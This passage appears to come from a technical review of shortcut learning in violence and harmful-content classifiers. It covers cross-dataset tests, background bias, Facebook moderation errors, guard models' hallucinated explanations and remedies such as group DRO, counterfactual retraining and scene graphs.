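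In 2016, Li and colleagues went further and called motion features "dispensable". They trained classifiers on image, sound and motion features from 10,900 short clips from 199 films. Fewer than 5% of the clips were violent. They also labelled the violent clips with ten subclasses, such as fights, blood and weapons, and trained a classifier for each. They measured average precision, which is higher when a system ranks violent clips above the others. A random ranking would score about 0.05.

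With the subclasses, images and sound scored 0.303, and adding all the motion features lowered the score to 0.279. Without the subclasses, the best combination included motion and scored 0.300, compared with 0.274 for images and sound. So the system could do without motion only when it had the subclasses, and the best systems with and without motion scored almost the same.

The result may also reflect the choice of features more than the nature of violence. Researchers designed these motion features by hand, and the best of them mainly described edges around moving points, not the movement itself. Several of the subclasses, including blood and weapons, are visible in a still frame. A film's soundtrack can also make a violent scene obvious when the picture doesn't. A silent surveillance clip of a shove has none of these cues.

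### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Coşkun, Çolhak and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance*, trained violence classifiers on RWF-2000, SCVD and Real-Life Violence Situations, and tested each classifier on all three datasets. SCVD contains footage in the style of city surveillance cameras, and Real-Life Violence Situations contains clips from mixed sources. The models turned each of 16 frames into an embedding and then combined the embeddings in sequence, so they could in principle use the order of the frames.

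The table gives the accuracy of the model that did best overall, with the AUC for telling violent clips from normal ones in brackets.

| Trained on | Tested on SCVD | Tested on RWF-2000 | Tested on Real-Life Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCVD | 99.4% (1.000) | 63.6% (0.711) | 62.7% (0.843) |
| RWF-2000 | 67.9% (0.739) | 82.8% (0.890) | 69.7% (0.875) |
| Real-Life Violence | 63.2% (0.647) | 60.9% (0.707) | 96.7% (0.995) |
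| All three | 99.4% (1.000) | 82.8% (0.901) | 97.7% (0.997) |

The model trained on SCVD was almost perfect on its own test clips but wrong on more than a third of clips from elsewhere. That pattern fits a shortcut, but part of the loss has a simpler cause: the model's threshold was wrong for the new dataset. On Real-Life Violence, the model was only 62.7% accurate, but it ranked a violent clip above a normal one 84.3% of the time (its AUC), so it could often tell the two apart.

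A model trained on both SCVD and RWF-2000 supports this reading. Its accuracy on Real-Life Violence was 78.0%, 8 points higher than that of the model trained on RWF-2000 alone, but its AUC was almost the same (0.874). The extra training data seems to have shifted the scores so that the threshold classified more videos correctly, without improving how the model ranked them.

A bad threshold can't explain the worst results, because they are also poor when measured by AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The model trained on Real-Life Violence had an AUC of only 0.647 on SCVD, so much of what it had learned didn't carry over. It may have relied on a background or a type of camera. But Coşkun and colleagues point out that such datasets also differ in viewpoint, lighting, compression and how people labelled the clips. A model with a sensible idea of violence could still fail on footage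 shot from an unfamiliar angle or labelled using a different definition.

The scores on the models' own datasets may also be too high if clips from one recording ended up in both the training and test sets, because a classifier could then do well by recognising the place. Comparing accuracy with and without the overlapping clips would show how much of the 99.4% is due to the overlap.

A classifier that relies on motion can still do worse on videos from a different source. Tirupattur trained motion classifiers separately on hockey clips and Hollywood films, and each did worse on the other collection than a classifier trained on that collection. He took the motion information from the video files' compression data, and suspected that differences in format and resolution caused the gap. A classifier could therefore learn a shortcut from how a file stores movement, just as an image classifier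 can learn one from colour.

### People in the wrong place

Researchers can test for reliance on the background more directly by changing it while keeping the action the same. They have mostly done this with action-recognition models, which label everyday activities, rather than with violence classifiers.

Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, used videos of a person doing one thing against the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. They counted how often a model, choosing from 400 actions, named the person's action and how often it named the action that belonged to the background.

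| Model | Named the person's action (%) | Named the background's action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only (video classifier) | 11.7 | 26.2 |
| CLIP (middle frame only) | 4.3 | 15.1 |
| SigLIP2 (middle frame only) | 4.1 | 20.0 |

All three followed the background more often than the person. However, CLIP gave neither answer for about 81% of the videos, so the test shows its preference in only about 19% of cases. Critics found the same weakness in the test that used pictures of cats with elephant skin.

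The effect also varied greatly between backgrounds. CLIP predicted "presenting weather forecast" 89% of the time when the background came from a weather forecast, but never predicted "dancing ballet" when it came from a video of ballet. Some backgrounds probably include objects that are strong evidence for the wrong label, such as a Christmas tree or a pineapple. A violence classifier might similarly rely on a boxing ring but not on an ordinary street, so an average over all settings could hide a strong shortcut.

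Zhou and colleagues then gave vision-language models five choices, including the action the person was performing and the action the background suggested. The largest model, InternVL3-78B, chose the person's action 45.7% of the time and the background's action 48.4% of the time. A version about a tenth of the size chose the background's action 48.8% of the time, so the larger model made fewer random mistakes but relied on the background about as much.

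When given more frames, the model predicted the person's action more often and the action suggested by the background less often. Zhou and colleagues attribute this improvement to information about movement, but extra frames also make it more likely that at least one shows a clear pose. If the improvement remained after the frames were shuffled, it would be due to those extra views and not to the order of events.

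In another experiment, removing everything but the people from ordinary videos lowered Slow-Only's accuracy from 49.9% to 23.5%. The drop measures how useful the removed parts were, but those parts may have included objects as well as scenery. Keeping only the people in a violent clip could remove a knife along with the kitchen, and a classifier that then missed the attack would not necessarily have been relying on the kitchen.

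Computer-generated scenes allow a cleaner comparison because the software can repeat exactly the same movement in each setting. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) tested five models on actions shown in an autumn park, a grey city square and a bright stadium. Accuracy varied with the setting, especially for golf and celebrating. The settings differ in both colours and objects, so the test doesn't show whether the models responded to a low-level or a contextual cue. Recolouring the park to match the city square would help separate the two.

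The same method would work for violence. A tester could place the same staged shove in a bar, a school corridor and a living room, then do the same with a hug. If the score depended more on the room than on what the people did, the classifier would be using the room as a shortcut.

### Cockfights, car crashes and a car wash

In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal Facebook documents that described mistakes by the company's moderation systems. According to Ars Technica's summary, *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021), the systems had flagged cockfights as car crashes and labelled livestreams by mass shooters as paintball games or a trip through a car wash. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* reports that the cockfight errors puzzled Facebook's researchers for weeks.

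A shortcut could explain these errors. A livestreamed shooting and a paintball game may both show a gun from the point of view of the person holding it, so a classifier that relied on the viewpoint and the gun could confuse them. A classifier might similarly associate a view through a windscreen with car washes. The link between cockfights and car crashes is less obvious, though both can involve sudden, blurred movement. These are guesses, since the published accounts don't describe which features the systems used.

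Lack of training data is another possible explanation. In 2019, Facebook's systems failed to detect the livestream of a mass shooting in New Zealand. Writing for the company in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Rosen (2019) said that its systems needed many thousands of examples of a kind of content to detect it, and that such events were rare. He added that if the systems flagged thousands of video-game streams, reviewers could miss a real attack among them. Facebook therefore had a reason to accept some missed attacks in return for fewer false alarms, even if its classifier scored real attacks somewhat higher than games.

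A strange label could also result from the limited set of labels available. A system with few labels for violence involving animals may give a cockfight the closest one it has, even if it fits poorly. The label would then be weak evidence of what the classifier had detected.

The documents also show that in March 2021, Facebook's staff estimated that automated systems removed posts accounting for only 3–5% of the views of hate speech and 0.6% of the views of violence and incitement. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen (2021) replied that the most important measure was how much hate speech people saw, which was about 5 in every 10,000 views. These figures are compatible because the staff estimated what automated removal catches, while Rosen's figure covers what remains after all the company's interventions. Neither explains the errors on video, since both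 cover posts of every kind.

Facebook could have used the methods above to investigate why the cockfights scored high for car crashes. If single frames scored high, the cause would be something visible in a still, and editing the birds or their surroundings could narrow it down. If only the moving clip scored high, shuffling and reversing the frames would show whether their order mattered.

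## What reduces reliance on shortcuts

Switching to a guard model may not remove a suspected shortcut, such as judging a picture by its colour or setting. Developers make guard models by training general vision-language models on labelled images, and those images can contain the same misleading correlations as any other training set. This risk remains even though guard models read a written policy and some explain their verdicts.

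### Guard models on unfamiliar pictures

ShieldGemma 2 returns only a probability and was trained on labels from Gemini 2 Flash. LlavaGuard also explains its verdicts, but *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that LlavaGuard's training set had only about 5,000 samples, with one machine-written question and answer per image. The paper argues that such narrow training weakens a model's understanding of images and its ability to follow a policy.

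Their own guard model, also called SafeVision, can return either a label alone or a label with an explanation. To build its training set, they searched LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images, for pictures that might be harmful. Four vision-language models then checked each picture against its category's definition, and they kept only the pictures that all four models agreed belonged. Each picture came with six different questions and answers.

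After the model's first round of training, GPT-4o examined the model's mistakes and filled gaps in the policy. The model and three others then voted on which pictures to keep, and the model's own vote counted for more in each round. Xu and colleagues repeated this until the dataset or the accuracy stopped changing much. In a final stage, they gave the words of the verdict more weight than those of the explanation, and trained the model to prefer correct answers to its own earlier mistakes.

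This filtering could reinforce a shortcut. The pictures that best teach a model not to rely on red are exceptions, such as a serious injury with no visible blood. Several models may also be least likely to agree on these pictures.

SafeVision was right on 92.0% of the test images from its own data pipeline, compared with 83.4% for GPT-4o. The table gives the results on datasets from other sources.

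| Correct (%) | LlavaGuard (34B) | GPT-4o | SafeVision (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench | 61.6 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| LlavaGuard's dataset | 68.8 | 65.8 | 79.5 |
| Self-harm | 0.0 | 71.7 | 82.2 |
| Weapons | 0.0 | 82.8 | 98.9 |
| Sexual images | 92.1 | 93.2 | 95.1 |
| Cigarettes | 91.1 | 93.7 | 97.0 |
| Gunmen | 12.7 | 72.1 | 72.6 |
| Violence | 21.0 | 87.2 | 88.6 |

SafeVision's lead over GPT-4o shrinks to about one point on UnsafeBench. Xu and colleagues attribute LlavaGuard's scores of exactly zero on two datasets to its training. But LlavaGuard scored 91% on cigarettes, so the zeros could also mean that its categories or prompt didn't fit those two datasets.

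The last six datasets seem to contain only harmful pictures. NudeNet, which detects only nudity, scored exactly zero on five of them, and it would have classified some pictures correctly if any had been safe. The scores therefore measure how much harm a model catches, but not whether it also flags safe pictures, such as ones of ketchup.

*SenBen* (Akyon and Temizel, 2026) tested ShieldGemma 2 on 2,000 film frames, about half of which contained something sensitive. Its F1 for detecting sensitive frames was 0.161, compared with 0.583 for LlavaGuard. Both scores are below the 0.66 that flagging every frame would have achieved.

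Akyon and Temizel attribute ShieldGemma 2's result to the difference between AI-generated images and real films. The sensitive frames also include kissing, legal drugs and medical procedures, which ShieldGemma 2's policies don't cover. These missing categories can't fully explain the low score, because its average F1 was even lower, at 0.089, on the four kinds of content it supposedly covers. But its default policy forbids only shocking or gratuitous violence, and many film fights may be neither, so the poor score needn't mean it relies on a shortcut.

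### Explanations that mention things that aren't there

A written explanation at least gives moderators something to check. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked the explanations that guard models gave for their verdicts on memes. The memes came from four datasets, covering Covid-19, US politics, misogyny and LGBTQ+ people. The guards were general vision-language models from the Qwen family, not LlavaGuard or ShieldGemma 2.

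A language model first separated the descriptive parts of each explanation from the judgements and split them into single facts. "A man holds a red bottle" becomes four facts: there is a man, there is a bottle, the bottle is red and the man is holding it. A vision-language model then compared each fact with the meme and answered yes or no. The score is

visual evidence score = supported facts / all facts

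If the bottle is actually blue, the explanation scores 3/4. The checking model can make mistakes too, so some of the facts it rejected may have been true.

Wang and colleagues also looked for three errors of interpretation. Over-flagging means inventing a harmful meaning for a harmless meme. Under-flagging means explaining away the harm in a harmful one. Mis-attribution means correctly calling a meme harmful but getting the target, the type of harm or the meme's stance wrong. They counted these errors only in explanations whose visual facts were all supported, to keep them separate from visual errors. The table gives the error rates for Qwen3.5-27B, the newest model they tested, when it explained its verdicts without extra tools or steps.

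| Error rate (%) | Covid-19 | US politics | Misogyny | LGBTQ+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported visual facts | 28.2 | 27.5 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| Over-flagging | 18.2 | 11.1 | 15.8 | 19.4 |
| Under-flagging | 7.1 | 8.9 | 34.8 | 13.9 |
| Mis-attribution | 20.5 | 35.6 | 18.3 | 40.9 |

About a quarter of the visual facts had no support in the picture. Wang and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to report harm that isn't there than to miss real harm, but the misogyny memes are a clear exception. Mis-attribution matters most for finding shortcuts, because mis-attributed verdicts count as correct in an accuracy score.

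Better verdicts didn't reliably come with better explanations. On the Covid-19 memes, turning each meme into text before reasoning about it raised the accuracy of an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 66.4% to 72.0%, but lowered the share of supported facts from 73.3% to 63.9%. A version of the model with more than four times as many parameters also gave slightly less accurate descriptions when it answered directly.

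Letting models crop and enlarge the picture didn't reliably help either. Models made more mistakes about colours, numbers and relationships, which often need a closer look, than about which objects were present. When one method let Qwen2.5-VL-7B decide whether to use these tools, the model used them on only 21% to 28% of the memes in three datasets, and many of its crops kept nearly the whole picture.

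To fix this, Wang and colleagues rewarded tool use only when it made the explanation more accurate. During training, the model writes several explanations for each meme and can use the tools. A program compares each explanation's visual evidence score F with F_ref, the score of an explanation that the original model wrote without tools:

- The reward is +1 if F is higher than F_ref by more than a small margin.
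- It is −1 if F is lower by more than that margin.
- Otherwise it is 0.

The program also rewards the correct verdict, the right format and a high F. After this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's share of supported facts rose from 73–81% across the four datasets to 94–98%, and its accuracy rose by 6 to 17 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the rewards for accurate descriptions raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points, so much of the accuracy gain from the full program probably came from training on the task.

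The score used to evaluate the result was also part of the training reward, and a model can score highly by being vague. In one meme, a man offers bleach as a medicine against the virus. A rival method described the bleach as cough drops and classified the meme as harmless. The retrained model correctly flagged the meme, but its explanation mentioned only "a product", which is accurate but leaves out what makes the meme dangerous.

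### When an accurate explanation is not the cause

Suppose a guard model flags the photograph of the injured hand and correctly explains that it shows a deep cut. The model may still have flagged the picture because of the red stain and then described what else it could see. It might flag the ketchup stain for the same reason and describe a cut that isn't there.

These models write one word at a time, so an explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Wang and colleagues asked for the explanation first, but the model might still not use it to reach the verdict.

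Training can also teach a model to justify an answer it already has. *SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) trained a video classifier on examples of step-by-step reasoning, which another model wrote after being given each clip and its correct label. The examples therefore reach the correct label whether or not the reasoning was needed to find it.

An explanation can describe an image well without showing why the model reached its verdict. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate explanations for precision, brevity and consistency with the image. SafeVision's explanations averaged 8.99 out of 10 and LlavaGuard's averaged 5.66. Those ratings would be the same if the model had based its verdict only on the amount of red in the image.

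To find what caused a verdict, a tester has to edit the evidence that the model's explanation cites, for example by replacing a cut with healthy skin and leaving the red stain. If the model still flags the picture, the cut wasn't necessary for the verdict.

### Balancing and editing the training data

Developers can also weaken a shortcut by rebalancing the training data. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe pictures, and red dominates 900 of the harmful ones and 100 of the safe ones. Keeping 100 pictures from each of the four combinations of label and colour would make red useless for predicting the label, but it would discard 80% of the data. Alternatively, developers could keep every picture and count the 200 exceptions (harmful pictures not dominated by red and safe pictures that are) nine times each, but the network might memorise those 200 and still use red for the rest.

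Balancing works only for cues that the developers have thought of and labelled. It also becomes impractical with many cues. Five cues that are each present or absent give 32 combinations, or 64 with the two labels, and some of those groups may be almost empty.

Augmentation adds altered copies of the training pictures. Randomly changing all the colours would stop a classifier from relying on red, but it would also remove real evidence of blood. Developers could make more targeted changes by recolouring sauces, shirts and walls in safe pictures and keeping the label "safe". For harmful pictures, they could add copies in which the blood is less visible but people can still recognise the injury.

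There is some evidence that training on altered images helps. ResNet-50 relied less on local shape when trained with a newer recipe, which included more varied alterations. In the SafetyPairs study, adding edited safe copies to the training data improved simple harm classifiers, though the extra data may explain part of that gain.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, keeps all the pictures but changes the goal of training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all of them. Group DRO calculates the average loss L_g within each group and minimises the largest:

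min_θ max_g L_g(θ), where L_g(θ) = (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, n_g is the number of pictures in group g, and ℓ is the loss on one picture x_i with label y_i.

In a two-group example, 900 pictures fit the rule that red means harm and 100 are exceptions. The losses below are invented.

| Classifier | Loss on 900 typical pictures | Loss on 100 exceptions | Overall average | Worst group |
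|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies mostly on red | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.29 | 2.0 |
| Relies mostly on injuries | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training prefers the classifier that relies on red, because its average loss is lower. Group DRO prefers the other one.

The training program gives each group a weight. After each step, it multiplies the weight by e^(ηL_g), where L_g is the group's loss and η controls how fast the weights change, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If both groups start at 50% and η is 0.1, the losses of the classifier that relies on red raise the exceptions' weight to about 55% after one step. The weight keeps growing as long as the exceptions have the higher loss.

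This method requires developers to know which group every training picture belongs to, so they must already suspect the shortcut. It too can fail if the classifier memorises the exceptions, because the training loss is then close to zero in both groups.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the feature that should determine its classification, but its last layer may give that feature too little weight. In that case, developers can retrain only the last layer on a small set of images in which every group is equally common. Only the images in that set need group labels.

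Many harm classifiers are a small network on top of CLIP, so retraining just that network on balanced data would take little compute. But this retraining can't recover details that CLIP's embeddings leave out.

### Correction with generated counterfactuals

Edited pictures can correct a classifier as well as test it. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, describe a method with four steps:

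1. A program changes one feature in a picture's embedding, and an image generator redraws the picture to match.
2. The classifier judges the new picture, and the program looks for edits that change its verdict.
3. A teacher, who can be a person or a trusted model, decides whether the edit changed the feature that should determine the label. If it did, the picture is no use for correction and the program discards it. If only something irrelevant changed, the program adds the new picture to the training data with the original label.
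4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged dataset.

For a harm classifier, the original might be a picture of pasta in a pale sauce, correctly labelled safe. If the classifier flags a copy with red sauce but the teacher still identifies it as pasta, the copy is added to the training data with the label "safe".

Bender and Morik compared this with group DRO and last-layer retraining on two tasks with strong shortcuts. In one, a network judged the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background matched the answer in 98% of the training pictures. In the other, it judged whether a person was blond, and gender was the shortcut. The table gives the average of the four groups' accuracies, so a rule that used only the shortcut would score 50%.

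| Method | What developers need | Squares (%) | Blond hair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 51.1 | 74.3 |
| Group DRO | A group label for every training picture | 61.3 | 73.0 |
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set with group labels | 52.1 | 77.5 |
| Generated counterfactuals | An image generator and a teacher | 91.9 | 78.3 |

The large gain on squares partly reflects an easy set-up. The embeddings came from a network trained to output the position of the square and the brightness of both the square and the background, so the program could edit exactly the right property. On blond hair, the new method beat last-layer retraining by only 0.8 points on 1,000 test pictures, which could be chance. Both older methods also had few exceptions to learn from, only 2% of the training pictures.

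In an extended study, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) added a way to find unknown shortcuts. Their program tries thousands of features and ranks them by how many edited pictures change the classifier's verdict. Developers don't need to name the shortcut in advance, but a person has to recognise it by comparing pictures from before and after the edits and marking the features that shouldn't matter.

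The search found that a classifier trained to distinguish freight cars from passenger cars leaned towards "freight car" when a picture showed a view down empty rail tracks. Correcting the classifier raised its average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. This is only weak evidence that the correction worked, because the original classifier had misclassified just two of the 45 test pictures with tracks.

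In a better test, the researchers introduced the shortcut themselves by choosing training pictures so that a jet of water indicated a fireboat rather than a lifeboat. Correction raised accuracy from 93.4% to 98.1% on pictures without a jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on pictures with one. The gap between the two shrank from 5.4 to 1.2 percentage points, as we would expect if the classifier relied less on the jet.

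Correction worked less well when the shortcut was the whole background. In classifying crocodiles and lizards, it raised average group accuracy only from 57% to 64%. This removed 16.3% of the error, compared with 5.4% for group DRO and none for last-layer retraining.

Having a person judge every edit is slow, so Bender and colleagues also tried asking for one judgement per feature. On the squares, this worked as well as judging every edit. On blond hair, it removed 20.9% of the error instead of 32.7%, because one feature's edits often changed several things. Generating the pictures is now fairly fast, at about 14 faces a second on one high-end processor.

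The classifiers in these comparisons judged squares, numbers, hair colour, tumours, reptiles and vehicles, not harmful content. Applying the method to harm classifiers would require a generator that can draw the relevant scenes convincingly. Developers could avoid making new harmful pictures by editing only safe ones, as in the pasta example. That could reduce false alarms, but it would help less with harmful pictures that the classifier misses because they lack the usual cue.

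### Scene graphs

Another approach is to make a classifier list its evidence in a fixed form. Akyon and Temizel's dataset, SenBen, labels film frames with scene graphs, which record the people and objects in a picture, their attributes and the relationships between them. In one graph, an arrow labelled "hitting" might run from an aggressive man to a distressed woman. The graph also gives each person's position, so a moderator can check each part of the graph against the picture.

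SenBen has 13,999 frames from 157 films, with different films in the training and test sets. Gemini 3 Pro drafted the labels and one of the researchers corrected them, for under $250 in total. All the frames come from in or near sensitive scenes, but only half show something sensitive, so a classifier can't do well just by telling one kind of film from another, as it could with the Movies Fight dataset.

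Akyon and Temizel trained a small model to produce the graphs, along with 16 tags such as "violence" and "nudity". They changed the training to emphasize rare but important words such as "stabbing", which ordinary training can neglect because most of the text is coordinates and punctuation. With all their changes, the combined F1 for tags, objects, attributes and relationships rose from 0.389 to 0.428.

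The small model takes 0.73 seconds per frame and 1.2 GB of memory, compared with 5.6 seconds and 18.8 GB for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model that scores 0.340. Gemini 3 Pro scores 0.647, but it has an advantage because it drafted the labels. The small model is weakest at identifying relationships, which often distinguish an attack from a hug. It finds 24% of them, while Gemini finds 73%.

Akyon and Temizel argue that when a model outputs a scene graph, the output is itself the explanation. But in their most accurate model, a separate part of the network assigns the tags from the visual features, without using the graph. Adding this part raised the F1 for tags from 0.516 to 0.594. The graph may therefore correctly show a man holding a knife even when the model assigned the "violence" tag because of the dark lighting.

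A developer could fix that by calculating the verdict from the graph alone, with a rule such as "flag any picture in which one person is hitting another". The network could still use a shortcut to build the graph, for example by adding "hitting" to it whenever it detects a boxing ring. That would be easier to find than a shortcut hidden in a single score, because a tester could see which part of the graph was wrong. The published scores measure how accurate the graphs and tags are, not which visual cues produced them.

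### Fast and slow screening of video

SafeLens, the video system that Nahin and colleagues built, reasons in writing only about difficult clips. A vision-language model turns the whole clip into an embedding, and a small classifier called a probe assigns one of seven labels. If the probe's confidence is at least 0.9, its label is final. Otherwise, a second model captions each sampled frame. The main model then receives the clip, the policy, the captions and the probe's scores, and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

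The table gives the results on AI-generated clips, with accuracy averaged over the seven labels. The false positive rate is the share of safe clips that the system didn't label safe.

| System | Average accuracy (%) | False positive rate (%) | Seconds per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 73.1 | 12.4 | 0.04 |
| Reasoning on every clip | 76.7 | 21.6 | 5.02 |
| SafeLens | 76.7 | 20.5 | 1.76 |

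SafeLens was as accurate as reasoning on every clip and took about a third of the time. It also beat GPT-5.4, which averaged 59.1% but had a false positive rate of only 9.2%. SafeLens wrongly flagged many more safe clips than the probe alone did. Its gain came mostly from catching more misinformation and abuse, so the probe alone might be the better choice for a service whose uploads are nearly all safe.

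A shortcut can affect the result of this design in two ways. If the probe is highly confident because a clip contains a lot of red, the clip never reaches the reasoning stage. If the probe is less confident, its scores still go into the prompt and may sway the main model. Captions that mention ketchup could counteract this, but they describe each frame separately and may miss what happens between frames. The embedding covers the whole clip, so the system could in principle use the order of events, as an order-aware detector does.

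Nahin and colleagues also cleaned the training data. They began with the public part of SafeWatch, a collection of videos with mostly machine-made labels, and kept about 48,000 samples. For each training clip i and validation clip j, they estimated

influence(i, j) = ∇ℓ_i · ∇ℓ_j

where ∇ℓ is the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to increase the loss on that clip fastest. A positive value means that learning from clip i should also reduce the error on clip j. They kept clips that helped on average with validation clips of the same category and did no harm on average across all categories.

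Removing training clips that seem unhelpful on a validation set can eliminate wrong labels, but it can also eliminate useful exceptions. If nearly all the violent validation clips are dark, a correctly labelled attack in bright sunlight may seem unhelpful. Including bright attacks and dark but harmless scenes in the validation set would make that less likely.

The reported accuracies don't show whether the reasoning stage corrects the probe's shortcuts or repeats them. A tester could check this by running recoloured copies of the same clips through the probe alone and through the full system. If recolouring changed the probe's classifications much more often than the full system's, the reasoning stage would be reducing the reliance on colour.
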